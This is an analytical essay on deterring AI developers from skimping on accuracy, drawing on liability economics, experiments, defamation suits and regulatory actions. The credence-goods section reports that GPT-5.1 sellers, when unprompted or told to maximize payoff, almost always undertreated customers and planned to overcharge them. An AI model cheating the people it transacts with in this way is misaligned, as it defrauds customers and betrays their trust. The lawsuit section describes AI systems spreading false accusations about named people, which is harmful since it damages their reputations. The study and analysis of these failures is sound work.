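The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that offenders compare what they gain with the punishment multiplied by their chance of receiving it. The penalty must therefore rise as detection becomes less likely if it is to keep deterring them. If an offense does harm *H* and the offender is penalized with probability *p*, a penalty of *H*/*p* makes the offender pay for the whole harm on average.

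Suppose each false answer does 5 dollars of harm. In the running example, skimping saves the developer 10 million dollars a month but adds 20 million false answers, which do 100 million dollars of harm. The developer saves 50 cents per extra false answer, so ordinary compensation of 5 dollars deters skimping only if the developer pays it for at least one false answer in ten.

If the developer pays for only one error in a hundred, a court would have to award 50 dollars each time, ten times the harm, to deter skimping. Becker's rule sets the award at 500 dollars, because it makes the developer bear all the harm instead of just enough to remove the gain from skimping. But under strict liability, awards of 500 dollars would cost even a careful developer 100 million dollars a month, more than its profit of 90 million.

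Courts also can't collect more than a developer has. At OpenAI's established churn, the subscribers in the example are worth about 1.56 billion dollars. If authorities have less than a 0.64 percent chance of catching a month of skimping, the fine needed to deter it exceeds that value, and raising the fine above that value adds no deterrence. A small company reaches this limit sooner. One with 200,000 dollars that saves 20,000 a month by skimping is deterred only if it faces at least a 10 percent chance of a fine each month. De Chiara and colleagues note that when a company can't pay for the harm it causes, regulators may need to set rules in advance.

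### Liability and reputation in the laboratory

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, compared liability with reputation in an experiment with 936 participants. Each customer had a big or a small problem, and only the seller knew which. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 units and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. A solved problem was worth 10 units to the customer and an unsolved one nothing, but the customer had to pay either way. Undertreatment, which means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, is the closest equivalent of skimping.

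The researchers varied four conditions. Under liability, sellers had to solve the customer's problem. Under verifiability, customers could see which treatment they received, so sellers couldn't charge for the other one. In some sessions customers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds, which let sellers build a reputation, and in some they could choose among competing sellers. Liability was crucial to how well the market worked, while verifiability had at best a minor effect and reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient.

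In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both sellers and customers. The table compares how often sellers undertreated big problems in 16-round markets with competition but no liability.

| Sellers | Neither reputation nor verifiability | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
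| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |

Human customers who received nothing knew that the seller had undertreated them, so they detected every case. Sellers with a reputation to protect still undertreated 64 percent of big problems. One reason is that everyone knew the game would end after 16 rounds, which, as Klein and Leffler explained, weakens reputation from the last round backward. Prices also left sellers little profit to protect, since customers who could recognize sellers paid 5.80 units on average and the expensive treatment cost 6. AI developers have no known closing date, so the experiment probably understates how well reputation would restrain them.

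The study also overstates how well liability would work in practice, because its rules made undertreatment impossible for liable sellers, as if every victim won in court at no cost. The result shows the value of perfect enforcement, which no real court provides.

In single-round markets with neither liability nor verifiability, GPT-5.1 sellers given no goal, or told to maximize their payoff, always planned to undertreat and overcharge, and customers almost never bought from them. Under liability every customer bought, but these sellers charged 8 units for either treatment, which left customers only slightly better off than if they had not bought. Over 16 rounds without liability, prices fell and most customers entered the market, but customers responded to prices and did little to punish fraud. The prompts reminded sellers without liability that they had no legal obligation to solve anyone's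 problem, which may have encouraged some of the cheating.

### Whether the developer or the professional should pay

When a professional relies on a false answer and harms a client, a court can make either the professional or the developer pay. De Chiara and colleagues compare the two rules. Take a surgeon who asks an AI system whether to operate. An operation is worth 4 units to her, but in 30 percent of cases it would harm the patient, costing the patient 20 and her own reputation 4. Suppose the AI's information is sound 80 percent of the time, and otherwise its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. For 0.2 units she can check it, which exposes 80 percent of unsound recommendations. (All these figures except the first 80 percent come from the economists' own illustration.)

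When the AI recommends operating, the chance of harm is 4.5 percent. If the surgeon is liable, checking raises her expected payoff from 2.91 to 3.10, so she checks. If the developer is liable, checking lowers her expected payoff from 3.82 to 3.28, so she doesn't. Checking costs her money and sometimes makes her give up an operation she would have profited from, while the developer would pay for any injury. With these figures, she wouldn't check no matter how inaccurate the system was.

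Making only the surgeon liable has the opposite defect, because the developer then spends nothing on accuracy. She can't see how much it spends, so she won't pay more when it spends more. Courts that fine lawyers for filing invented precedents have created something like this arrangement. The fines give lawyers a reason to check but don't give developers a reason to improve.

A liable developer invests in accuracy to avoid paying damages. But if it expects the surgeon to catch 80 percent of unsound recommendations, a given improvement in accuracy saves it only a fifth as much in damages as it would if the surgeon caught none. Better checking by professionals can therefore lead developers to build less accurate systems.

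The better rule depends on how accurate the technology is. When AI systems are often wrong, professionals' checks prevent a lot of harm, so professionals should pay for errors. When systems are accurate enough that checking adds little, developers should pay, because only they can improve accuracy further. On the economists' figures, developers should start paying when the AI's information would be sound about 65 percent of the time without extra spending by the developer. About 83 percent of recommendations would then be correct, because those based on unsound information are right half the time by luck. The exact threshold depends on invented costs, and the model has only one developer.

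A compromise is to make the developer pay only if the professional checked the answer. De Chiara and colleagues find that professionals would then check too much, sometimes just to shift the blame. Professionals would also have to prove in court that they had checked. Once systems became so accurate that professionals stopped checking, the developer would never have to pay and would stop investing.

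If professionals could see how accurate a system was, it would be enough to make them liable and not the developer. They would pay more for a more accurate system, so the developer would profit from improving it. Reliable audits could therefore reduce the need to make developers liable.

### Penalties and users who check

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models how users' trust and developers' behavior change together. Developers offer safe or unsafe AI over ten rounds, and users can adopt it blindly, avoid it, or adopt it and pay to check on the developer. Both groups tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. In the main example, a developer earns 4 units a round from each user who adopts its AI, and safety costs it 0.5.

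If no user checks, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns 4 minus the penalty, so being safe is more profitable only if the penalty exceeds 0.5. A user who checks every round abandons an unsafe developer after the first round. The unsafe developer then averages at most 0.4 a round from that user, so being safe is more profitable even without a penalty. With a penalty of only 0.1, developers would stay safe as long as at least about 11 percent of adopters checked every round.

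Checking costs money, so when every developer is safe, users who don't check earn more than those who do. Users then check less often, until developers can profit from being unsafe. In simulations with a penalty of 0.1, developers stayed safe when checks were cheap. When each check cost an eighth of the benefit of safe AI, safety repeatedly collapsed and recovered. When it cost a quarter, most users eventually stopped using AI.

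Bashir and colleagues conclude that AI is both safe and widely used when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and users can still afford to check sometimes. Their equations suggest that a large enough penalty could keep developers safe even if nobody checked. But the model penalizes every unsafe developer whose AI is adopted. If real fines reached only one unsafe developer in twenty, they would have to be twenty times as large to have the same effect. Users who check provide some protection if authorities set fines too low. But a check in the model shows for certain whether a developer is unsafe, and a subscriber can't learn that from one false answer.

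### Lawsuits over false answers

Many of the lawsuits over false AI answers are for defamation. Someone who reads a false accusation against himself knows it is false and has a reason to act, while a subscriber who gets bad advice about hydrangeas may not notice the error. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in which the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams left the new legal questions for later. One is Starbuck's claim that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, which he says he learned from the chatbot itself.

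*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this claim as a way of proving actual malice. In the United States, public figures who sue for defamation must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. That is hard to show when no employee saw the answer before the user did.

Developers have less excuse for an error once a victim has complained. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge in Illinois let part of a suit by James Keene, a self-described former FBI operative, proceed. His amended complaint, filed in October, alleges that AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, kept making false claims about him long after he had told the company. One summary allegedly described him as serving a life sentence. Google has argued that its disclaimers mean ordinary users wouldn't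 take the summaries as fact, according to Mealey's' *Google* (2026).

A Munich court rejected a similar argument when it held Google directly liable on May 28, 2026, for false and defamatory claims in AI Overviews, as PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports. Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a summary was a statement in its own right and gave no sign of being unreliable, according to Connor of the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling isn't final.

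Google faces fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation of the court's order. It therefore has a strong reason to remove false claims that victims have reported, but much less reason to prevent errors that nobody has complained about. PPC Land reports that a search still returned a similar answer after the companies sent Google a formal warning.

Users have also sued over harm to themselves. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Harm that sudden and severe is easier to trace to a chatbot's answer than the effect of a useless supplement would be.

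Lawsuits are too rare to deter skimping unless each one is very expensive. A careful developer in the running example gives 240 million false answers a year. If ten of those led to damages, and skimping doubled both the false answers and the payments, each payment would have to average 12 million dollars to outweigh the savings.

### Consumer protection

Regulators can act before anyone is harmed. Their cases about hallucinations have mostly concerned what developers tell customers about errors. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed investigations of DeepSeek, Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI without finding that they had broken the law. The companies agreed to show permanent warnings about hallucinations below their chat windows and to tell people to verify answers before they buy or register. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations. The companies had 120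 days to comply before they could face fines, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

Warnings may lead some users to check more answers, which would raise the detection rate. But they don't increase what a false answer costs the developer, and they could reduce it if other courts accept Google's argument about disclaimers.

In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general's office said was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain to customers how it calculated such figures.

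Confirming a claim of one severe error per 100,000 summaries would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, but disproving it could be much easier. If the claim were true, the chance of two severe errors in the first 1,000 summaries would be only about 1 in 20,000. A regulator can therefore punish an exaggerated reliability claim with far less evidence than it would need to catch a small cut in reliability spending. Such penalties would also make honest benchmark scores more believable.

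The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive claims. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so false answers may not be its main concern. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The subpoenas don't mean that either company broke the law.
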